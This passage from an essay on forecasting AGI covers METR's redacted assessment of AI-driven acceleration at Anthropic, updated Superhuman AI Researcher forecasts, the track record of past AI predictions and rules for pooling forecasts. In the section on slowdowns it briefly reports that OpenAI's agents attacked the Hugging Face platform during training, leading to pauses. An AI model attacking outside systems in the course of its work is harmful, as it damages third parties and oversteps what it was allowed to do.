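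Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Xataka, the redactions included estimates of acceleration in training, the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster.

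The study gives fairly good evidence that the rise in Anthropic's scores has sped up. METR saw the data, published an interval and reported how the answer changes with the method. However, the conclusion relies on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks one could still argue from the public models alone that scores jumped once, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

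The evidence about the cause is much weaker, because METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. The staff polls are visible, but METR considers them very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's team also disagreed, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment. Both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the hidden evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

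The cause of faster progress matters more for a forecast than the speed does. If hiring or a new training method doubled the pace, progress may continue at the new rate or fall back, but if AI doubled it, better models could speed it up again. Even then, the doubling wouldn't show that this feedback loop could sustain itself, because a weaker loop can also raise the pace for a time. Cotra and Cunningham both work at METR, so their support for parts of this account isn't fully independent, though Cotra took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

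The study also covers only one company, Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and has an interest in appearing to move fast. METR, however, had no payment at stake and reached its own conclusions. The finding is strong enough for forecasters to take acceleration seriously, but it doesn't establish how much of the acceleration AI is causing.

### The AI Futures Project's response

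The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts within five days. In August it had anchored its model to the Automated Coder, but *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

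They estimate that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's estimates lead to a similar number, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8 = 1.74. That puts Anthropic about five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Even in Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

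Lifland and colleagues then filtered the model. It runs many simulations with different values for uncertain inputs, such as how much research depends on compute, and they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. They compared the result with several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
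| Extending the trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The predicted date moved later when the simulations also had to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because a typical simulation that reaches 1.7 by November had been growing faster than that. In a separate toy model by Davidson, superintelligence arrives in about a year, assuming software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration.

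All the authors now expect the SAR to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development significantly. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work, and so meet many definitions of AGI, will arrive before 2028.

Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it treats the observation as certain. Suppose a speed-up of 1.7 had a 4% chance in advance, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is real is

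(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

so a forecaster who trusted the old model would give the matching simulations only a quarter of the weight. A forecaster who had started at 20% would reach 67%. The authors have good reason not to trust the old 4% fully, since Anthropic's own system cards had been reporting rising estimates for weeks. But if the model was wrong about the speed-up, its surviving simulations may also be wrong about what comes next. The authors hadn't reached firm conclusions about why it failed, and they warned that they had written the update quickly and might have made errors.

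The other methods add less support than the same number of independent methods would, because most of them use Anthropic's figures from the same few months. An error in those figures, or a temporary speedup at the company, would bring forward several of the dates at once.

### Deliberate slowdowns

The SAR forecasts assume no substantial slowdown, but the forecasters are calling for one, and so is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Suppose someone gives the SAR a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. Their overall forecast is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%.

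In the summer of 2026, OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. It announced a wider pause in September after further incidents. A two-week delay is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these forecasts. But pauses can mislead forecasters who extrapolate trends, because a company that stops training for a few months may look as if it has reached a technical limit.

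The effect of a longer pause depends on what stops. If companies keep installing chips during a six-month pause in training, they can use those chips as soon as they resume. If half of progress comes from growing compute, such a pause delays progress by about three months, or less if researchers also keep working on algorithms. A ban on using AI for AI research would break the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. If AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, 12 months of progress would take about 20 months under the ban.

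Local opposition to data centres can slow AI development even if AI companies don't pause. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local objections. Having fewer data centres would slow progress most if compute is the bottleneck.

### What would settle the question

Outsiders could estimate the terms in the feedback equation if AI companies published how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues also want to know what share of technical advances comes from AI. To measure the compute bottleneck, a company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in the experiment, or asking managers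 how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

The same access at OpenAI and Google would show whether the acceleration is limited to Anthropic. METR could also repeat its assessment with the next few models. If Anthropic's pace stays at double its old rate, by October 2027 it will have made another two years' worth of progress at that old rate. If AI is causing the acceleration and its effect is compounding, the gain should be clearly larger, and models should also improve faster at work that computers can't grade. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. That analysis would be most useful to outsiders if it included the data behind METR's 80% figure.

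## Whose forecasts have come true?

METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which was more than several forecasters had expected. Nobody can check a forecast of AGI in the same way until its date has passed. But people have also forecast exam scores, company revenues and victories at board games, and many of those forecasts can now be checked.

### The founders' predictions

Turing (1950) expected that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes of questions. No program could do this in 2000. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

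Simon is better known for writing in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant AGI, because he went on to say that people would keep an advantage in some manual work, problem solving and face-to-face services. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, may never have made an even more famous prediction. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that he expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky said the magazine had made the quotation up. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

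Even without the doubtful quotations, the early record is poor. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, but by 1970 he didn't expect an ultraintelligent machine until around 1994. In the 1972 poll of computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The 50 years ended in 2022, so only the last group can still be right.

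AI researchers have not always promised AGI in twenty years. Muehlhauser found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, which did narrow commercial jobs such as configuring computer orders.

### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to study the record systematically. They started with a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range and the 50% date if it gave probabilities.

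The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. The researchers classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, and 21 of the expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the non-expert ones. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

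The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the database had no column for expertise. The authors had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, among others, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

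| Group | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a lot, though the data are sparse. Armstrong thought all of them except "everyone else" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away.

Armstrong and Sotala found the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date within 42 years. The 95 predictions also aren't independent. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of a similar collection to the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

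The predicted dates vary so widely that most of them must be wrong. But AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that the distribution as a whole could still be informative.

### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, AI Impacts also asked its respondents about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. Levermore (2023) judged that ten had happened by February 2023, compared with the roughly nine implied by the respondents' answers. Their Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%. The score would have worsened to 0.27 if every forecast had been 1.5 times longer, and to 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times shorter. Overall, the respondents' timing was about right, though they were too optimistic about robots and games and too pessimistic about text and code.

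The 2022 respondents did much worse on the same list. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander counted nine milestones that had arrived earlier than they expected and none that had arrived later. Their median forecast for when AI could win the World Series of Poker was 2027, although a program had already beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT met five more milestones three months after the survey, and the respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

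The count of nine milestones early and none late exaggerates how wrong the forecasts were. None of the 2022 medians was earlier than 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander counted them in 2023. The forecasts did fail, though. Alexander also reports that eight of the nine milestones were reached before the date by which respondents had given them even a 10% chance.

Alexander suspects that the 2016 respondents were partly lucky. In the second survey, six years after the first, the typical milestone's expected date became three years later. People may say a task is "about six years away" to convey that it is fairly hard, whatever year it is. If the task takes until 2022, that answer looks prescient when given in 2016 but foolish when given in 2022. Nine of the milestones that Alexander listed as unmet had a median forecast of 2026 in the 2016 survey, so a new count would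 be a better test.

### Benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the same questions to superforecasters and experts in 2022. Results for 38 of them appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament. On four questions about AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened:

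| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying each group's four probabilities together gives these results a probability about 65 times higher under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. This calculation is valid only if the four outcomes were independent, but they all depended on how fast language models improved. If they count as one surprise, the ratio is closer to 3.

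Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters weren't pessimistic about every technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, far more than the actual 0.01 million. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the formula either.

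People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI helped analyse a survey in which 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that can take expert mathematicians days, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They were seven points too high on a coding benchmark and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity one.

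The FrontierMath result depends partly on when the forecasts were made. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the best score had already passed the median pre-o3 forecast by the end of 2024, a year before the forecast date.

Forecasts from the LEAP panel, which began in 2025, were mostly too low as well. The table uses figures from Todd, who is on the panel:

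| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd, more optimistic than most | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | Todd, well above every group's average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
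| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

(Todd may be dating the time horizon by a model's release, since the panel's own survey gave the best measurement as 1.5 hours on 20 April.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted a score of 60% or more on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, even for 2030.

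Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misread low scores. If a score is doubling at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated the smaller rise as a gain of two points. Many other forecasters faced the same uncertainty about the trend, which helps explain why they were wrong in the same direction.

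### Mathematical results that still need checking

The largest surprise may be in research mathematics. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, around 2054. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

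In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians haven't validated the proof, and Todd says validation could take several years. Nobody can score these forecasts until then. A 10% forecast will have a squared error of 0.81 if the proof stands and 0.01 if AI hasn't met the condition by the deadline.

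OpenAI has also published solutions to hundreds of less famous problems, and says those without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. But even a few correct results, if important enough, would mean AI had met one of the 2016 survey's hardest milestones, proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. The survey's median forecast for that milestone was 2066.

Todd says Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted such progress. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

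### *AI 2027* and the company leaders

The *AI 2027* team has twice graded the scenario's unusually specific predictions. Observer (2026) reports that in February the team put actual progress at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated 70–90%. At that pace, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028.

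The scenario made large errors in both directions, which a single percentage doesn't show. It predicted that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2025 was less than an eighth of what the scenario implied. The authors also chose how to combine the measures, so an independent grader might reach a different figure. Still, they published a grade that made their scenario look too fast, and few other forecasters have been as open to checking.

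The scenario described the course of events its authors considered most likely, which came earlier than their median forecasts. Progress at 80% of the scenario's pace could therefore still be faster than some of them expected.

Company leaders have mostly predicted progress too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. When the six months ended in September, AI was writing far less than that across the software industry. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, but Anthropic later gave a figure of just over 80% for May. Amodei's prediction therefore came roughly true at Anthropic, some months late, but not in the rest of the industry.

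Amodei predicted in January 2026 that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish in six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest. This looks unlikely given OpenAI's October figures, in which its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help.

Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and suggests reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". Demis Hassabis said in early 2026 that AGI could be five years away. The same adjustment would change that to five to 15 years, or 2031 to 2041. But there is no evidence that an adjustment based on short forecasts also works for long ones.

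Leaders of AI companies see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to build, which should help them forecast the next year or two. But exciting predictions bring them investment and customers, and they usually lose little when a predicted date passes and the prediction hasn't come true. A proper test would list all their dated predictions before checking any, because people mostly remember the striking hits and the embarrassing misses.

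### Expecting little, correctly

Some forecasters who expected little were right. Todd and most others predicted that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or total employment by now, and it hasn't. Epoch AI's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

The aggregate figures could hide effects on particular groups. Observer cites an unemployment rate of 5.7% among recent American graduates at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% overall, and links the higher rate to AI doing entry-level tasks. The gap alone doesn't show how much of it AI caused.

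The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks its survey largely supports him, with revenue as the major exception. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers evidently found the models more useful than forecasters had expected. Still, $30 billion is only about 0.1% of American GDP, so revenue could double several times before it showed clearly in national statistics.

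Predicting no change in GDP also deserves limited credit, because that prediction is right in most years whatever AI is doing. Its success is evidence against forecasts of mass unemployment by 2026, but it barely helps to decide between forecasts of AGI in 2030 and 2060.

### From a good record to an AGI date

The tournament's organisers found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, including the risk from AI. Epoch AI's survey similarly showed that people with very different timelines can forecast benchmarks about equally well.

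Eli Lifland expects AGI much sooner than Ege Erdil does, and Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to how far each trusts benchmarks to measure progress towards it. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is ten doublings of the time horizon away and has assumed seven months for each. If they learn that the horizon doubles every four months, they should shorten their estimate from 70 months to 40. Someone who thinks AGI depends on an ability the benchmarks don't test could accept the same correction and keep their estimate.

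The choice of questions also affects which forecasters look accurate. Simple formulas did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. A forecaster who always predicts no change would do well on those questions but terribly on FrontierMath. Todd's list is weighted towards benchmark scores and revenue, which have grown quickly. A list about household robots would probably make the optimists look less accurate.

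Metaculus's measured accuracy on AI depends a lot on which questions are counted. One analysis gave the Metaculus community a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, barely better than always saying 50%. *Exploring Metaculus’s AI track record* counters that this score came from a small subset, and that the community clearly beat simple baselines on the full set. However, Alexander cites a comparison in which Metaculus beat Laplace's rule by a smaller margin on AI questions than on questions in general, though the AI questions may have been harder.

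Individual forecasters' records give some evidence about which methods work. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored 0.22 on his predictions about AI. He did best where he knew the field or could extend a numerical trend, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or a sense that a topic was fashionable. This fits the tournament's result that people struggled to beat trend extrapolation, but both results concern forecasts of a few years at most.

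There is hardly any evidence about how accurate longer forecasts are. Cold Takes describes a search for systematic studies of past futurists, which mainly found that their records are hard to judge. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

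## Combining forecasts that disagree

Track records don't yet show which approach to forecasting AGI is best, so most forecasters combine several, usually by taking some kind of average. Two common kinds can give very different answers. If one forecast gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2035 and another gives it 50%, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

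The linear average multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

pooled probability = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

The weights add up to 1. If they are equal, the pooled probability is (1% + 50%) / 2 = 25.5%.

The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), and then multiplies them together:

pooled odds = *o*₁^*w*₁ × *o*₂^*w*₂ × …

A 1% chance is odds of 1/99, and a 50% chance is odds of 1. With equal weights, the pooled odds are √(1/99 × 1) = 0.1005, which is a probability of 0.1005 / 1.1005, or about 9%.

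This difference can change a decision. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $8 billion of damage if AGI arrived by 2035. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of AGI by then is above 12.5%, so it is worthwhile under the linear average but not under the geometric mean. If the preparations would prevent $20 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 5%, and the spending is worthwhile under either rule.

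### The case for each rule

The linear average suits someone who thinks one of the forecasts is right but doesn't know which. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of AGI is exactly 25.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear average partly for this reason. It adds that no unreliable source can move a linear average far. Under the geometric mean, one person who answers 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, whatever the others answer.

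The geometric mean can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters divide the future into the same three periods, and each gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives in a different period and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean gives every period about 31.5%, for a total of about 94.5%, although each forecaster's own probabilities total 100%. The linear average gives each period a third. Forecasters can avoid this problem by pooling the chance that AGI has arrived *by* each date, but the resulting curve differs from the one they would get by pooling the periods and rescaling the total to 100%.

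The main argument for the geometric mean is that the linear average nearly ignores very low probabilities, even though they may reflect real knowledge. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.1%, the linear average is about 5%. If the second forecaster says 0.01% instead, the linear average is still about 5%, but the geometric mean falls from 1.0% to 0.3%. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The linear average is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain. A reply pointed out that on another question the tenth person might be the only one who had looked up the answer, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which case it is.

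The geometric mean has also done better in tests. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues found it more accurate than the linear average on 69 geopolitical questions that 1,300 people had answered. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, it had a better Brier score than the linear average, 0.116 compared with 0.122. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than switching from one average to the other. Without that weighting, the geometric mean scored 0.130.

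One explanation is that some people follow the same news more closely than others. Another commenter simulated experts who watch the same stream of evidence and stop at different times. The geometric mean did better because the experts who had seen the most evidence tended to give the most extreme forecasts. This simulation describes people on a forecasting platform reasonably well, but it is a poor description of models with contradictory assumptions, for which the linear average makes more sense.

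### When to sharpen a pooled forecast

Both rules give an answer between the lowest and highest forecasts, which can be wrong if the forecasters know different things. Suppose two experts start from a 10% chance of AGI by some date, study separate evidence and each arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence triples the odds, from 1/9 to 1/3. If the evidence is independent, the combined odds are 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, a probability of 50%.

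Forecasters try to correct for this by "extremizing" the pooled forecast. They raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. Powers between about 1.2 and 3.9 worked best in Satopää and colleagues' data. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and worsened a score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

Sharpening is risky for AGI because the right direction depends on the starting point. In the example, squaring the pooled odds of 1/3 gives 1/9, or 10%, when the right answer is 50%. The usual formula assumes that everyone started at 50%, so it treats two forecasts of 25% as evidence against AGI, even though they are evidence for it if the experts started at 10%. Forecasters could instead sharpen away from an agreed base rate, but they don't have one for AGI.

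### Epoch AI's weighting exercise

In a literature review written in 2022 and 2023, Epoch AI used both rules. It divided ten forecasts into those that came directly from a model and those that relied on someone's overall judgement. Eight staff members then weighted the forecasts within each group. They weighted models by how likely they thought the assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and judgements by how likely they thought the forecaster was to be well calibrated.

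| Forecast | Average weight | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 11% | after 2100 |
| *Phase Transitions and AGI* | 0.16 | 8% | after 2100 |
| Insight-based model | 0.03 | 8% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 25% | 2064 |
| *Pooled by linear average* | | 27% | 2089 |
| **Judgements** | | | |
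| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% | 2039 |
| Cotra's own forecast | 0.17 | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 44% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of 2022 | 0.08 | 40% | 2059 |
| *Pooled by geometric mean of odds* | | 57% | 2045 |

Epoch AI used the linear average for the models because they start from different assumptions, and each model's weight could represent the chance that its assumptions are right. It used the geometric mean for the judgements because each forecaster had already tried to consider everything.

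Applying both rules to the rounded figures for 2050 shows how much the choice matters. For the models, the linear average is

0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.16 × 8% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% = 28.9%

and the geometric mean of odds is 24.2%. (Epoch AI's own figure is 27% because it pooled smooth curves that it had fitted to each forecast.) For the judgements, both rules give 57%, since all five lie between 40% and 63%. The two rules usually differ by at most about three percentage points when every forecast is between 10% and 90%.

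Epoch AI warns that the pooled dates are even more sensitive to the rule used to combine the forecasts than to the weights. However, the weights matter more for the models' combined probability of arrival by 2050. One staff member gave Cotra's model a weight of 0.83, which would make the linear average 41%. Another gave it 0.14, which would make the average 16%.

These inputs are now out of date. The survey's date has since moved from about 2059 to 2042, and Metaculus's from 2039 to 2032. Half of the weight on models went to Cotra's, and Astral Codex Ten no longer considers that model's original forecast of around 2050 plausible. The method is still useful because anyone can replace the old inputs, but 2089 and 2045 are no longer current estimates.

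### Averaging forecasts that don't match

The forecasts in a pool may define AGI differently, as Epoch AI says of its own pool. Suppose two forecasters agree that by 2035 there is a 60% chance of AI that can do most jobs and a 30% chance of AI that can do all of them. If one reports the 60% and the other reports the 30%, they appear to disagree when they don't, and the average, 45%, isn't the probability that either of them gives to either event.

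It is also a mistake to pool conditional forecasts directly with unconditional ones. LEAP's forecast assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the AI Futures Project's assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Before pooling such forecasts with unconditional ones, a forecaster has to estimate how likely each condition is and what would happen if it failed. Forecasts that define AGI differently also need adjusting, for example by estimating how long after the easier milestone the harder one would come.

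Averaging medians instead of whole distributions causes a different problem. The insight-based model has only 3% of the weight in Epoch AI's pool. If its median were the year 30,000 instead of 3000, the weighted average of the medians would be 810 years later, even if the model's probabilities for this century did not change. Averaging probabilities, as AI Impacts does, avoids this.

### Counting the same evidence repeatedly

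Surveys, platforms and models use different procedures, but the forecasters behind them often react to the same evidence. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier partly because METR had released new time horizons. LEAP's panelists forecast the same measure, and Metaculus users can read both. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that several well-known forecasts of a coming singularity rely on METR's concept and data. 80,000 Hours says that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion.

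Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 and consults five sources. Each one, taken alone, would justify tripling the odds. The right conclusion depends on how many separate pieces of evidence lie behind the five:

| Separate pieces of evidence | Odds | Probability of AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 27 | 96% |

If all five sources are reacting to one chart, a forecaster who treats them as independent will be almost certain of AGI when the evidence supports a probability of only 25%. All five could also be wrong for the same reason. If the chart overstates AI's ability at real work and should have raised the odds by only half, the right probability is 14%.

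Averaging avoids the false certainty, since the average of five forecasts of 25% is still 25%. But it can make the average seem more reliable than it is. If the errors of any two of *n* forecasts have a correlation of *r*, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasts would. With a correlation of 0.8, five forecasts are worth 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2.

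Some forecasts in Epoch AI's pool overlap in this way. Cotra's own forecast is an update of her model, and staff who gave one a high weight tended to do the same for the other. Karnofsky also drew on several of the models. Epoch AI pooled models and judgements separately, so neither pooled date includes both Cotra's model and her own forecast, but averaging the two dates, 2089 and 2045, would count her work twice.

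Forecasts also overlap when forecasters consult each other. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for coding uplift partly out of deference to Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, so averaging his forecast with Lifland's counts some of Lifland's opinion twice. One remedy is to group sources by the evidence they use and give each group a single weight, divided among its members. Another is to look for different kinds of evidence, such as OpenAI's record of its agents' work or the prices of long-term bonds.

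### Explicit weights and overall judgement

When forecasters publish their weights, as Epoch AI did, critics can see where a conclusion comes from and recalculate it with different weights. The AI Futures Project gave coding uplift the most weight of its three anchors for the Automated Coder, partly because its forecasters think uplift's growth is closer to a steady exponential than time horizon's. Time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, and it tests coding ability more directly than revenue does.

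The forecasters each adjusted the weighted result. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three methods agreed. He also moved his date one month earlier because a fourth check, the pace of events compared with *AI 2027*, pointed to mid-2027.

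Other forecasters consider every method and then form one overall judgement without using a formula. Karnofsky did this around 2021, drawing on Cotra's model, Davidson's base rates and other work. He estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Samotsvety's members each made such a judgement, and the group then pooled them.

An overall judgement can allow for overlaps between sources and for things that no model includes, such as a war over Taiwan, but it is much harder to check. Three of the five judgements in Epoch AI's table give a higher chance by 2050 than any of the models. The forecasters may have known something that the models left out, or they may have influenced each other, and readers can't tell which from the final numbers.

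Turning someone's judgement into a curve can also distort it. Epoch AI fitted a curve to Karnofsky's figures for 2060 and 2100 and ignored the one for 2036. The curve gives a 24% chance by 2030, although his only near-term claim was "more than a 10% chance" by 2036. Epoch AI warned readers that the curve would miss important parts of his beliefs.

Forecasters are probably most transparent when they publish both the weighted result and the adjusted one and explain the difference, as the AI Futures Project does. They can later check whether the adjustments helped. Lifland reports that an earlier model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder, while his own median was 2030. By August 2026, he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

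### Planning for a range of futures

Sarma and colleagues advise policymakers to use forecasts to construct scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for, rather than optimise their plans around one date. Defence planners already work this way. They prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 even if they consider it unlikely, without waiting for everyone to agree on its probability.

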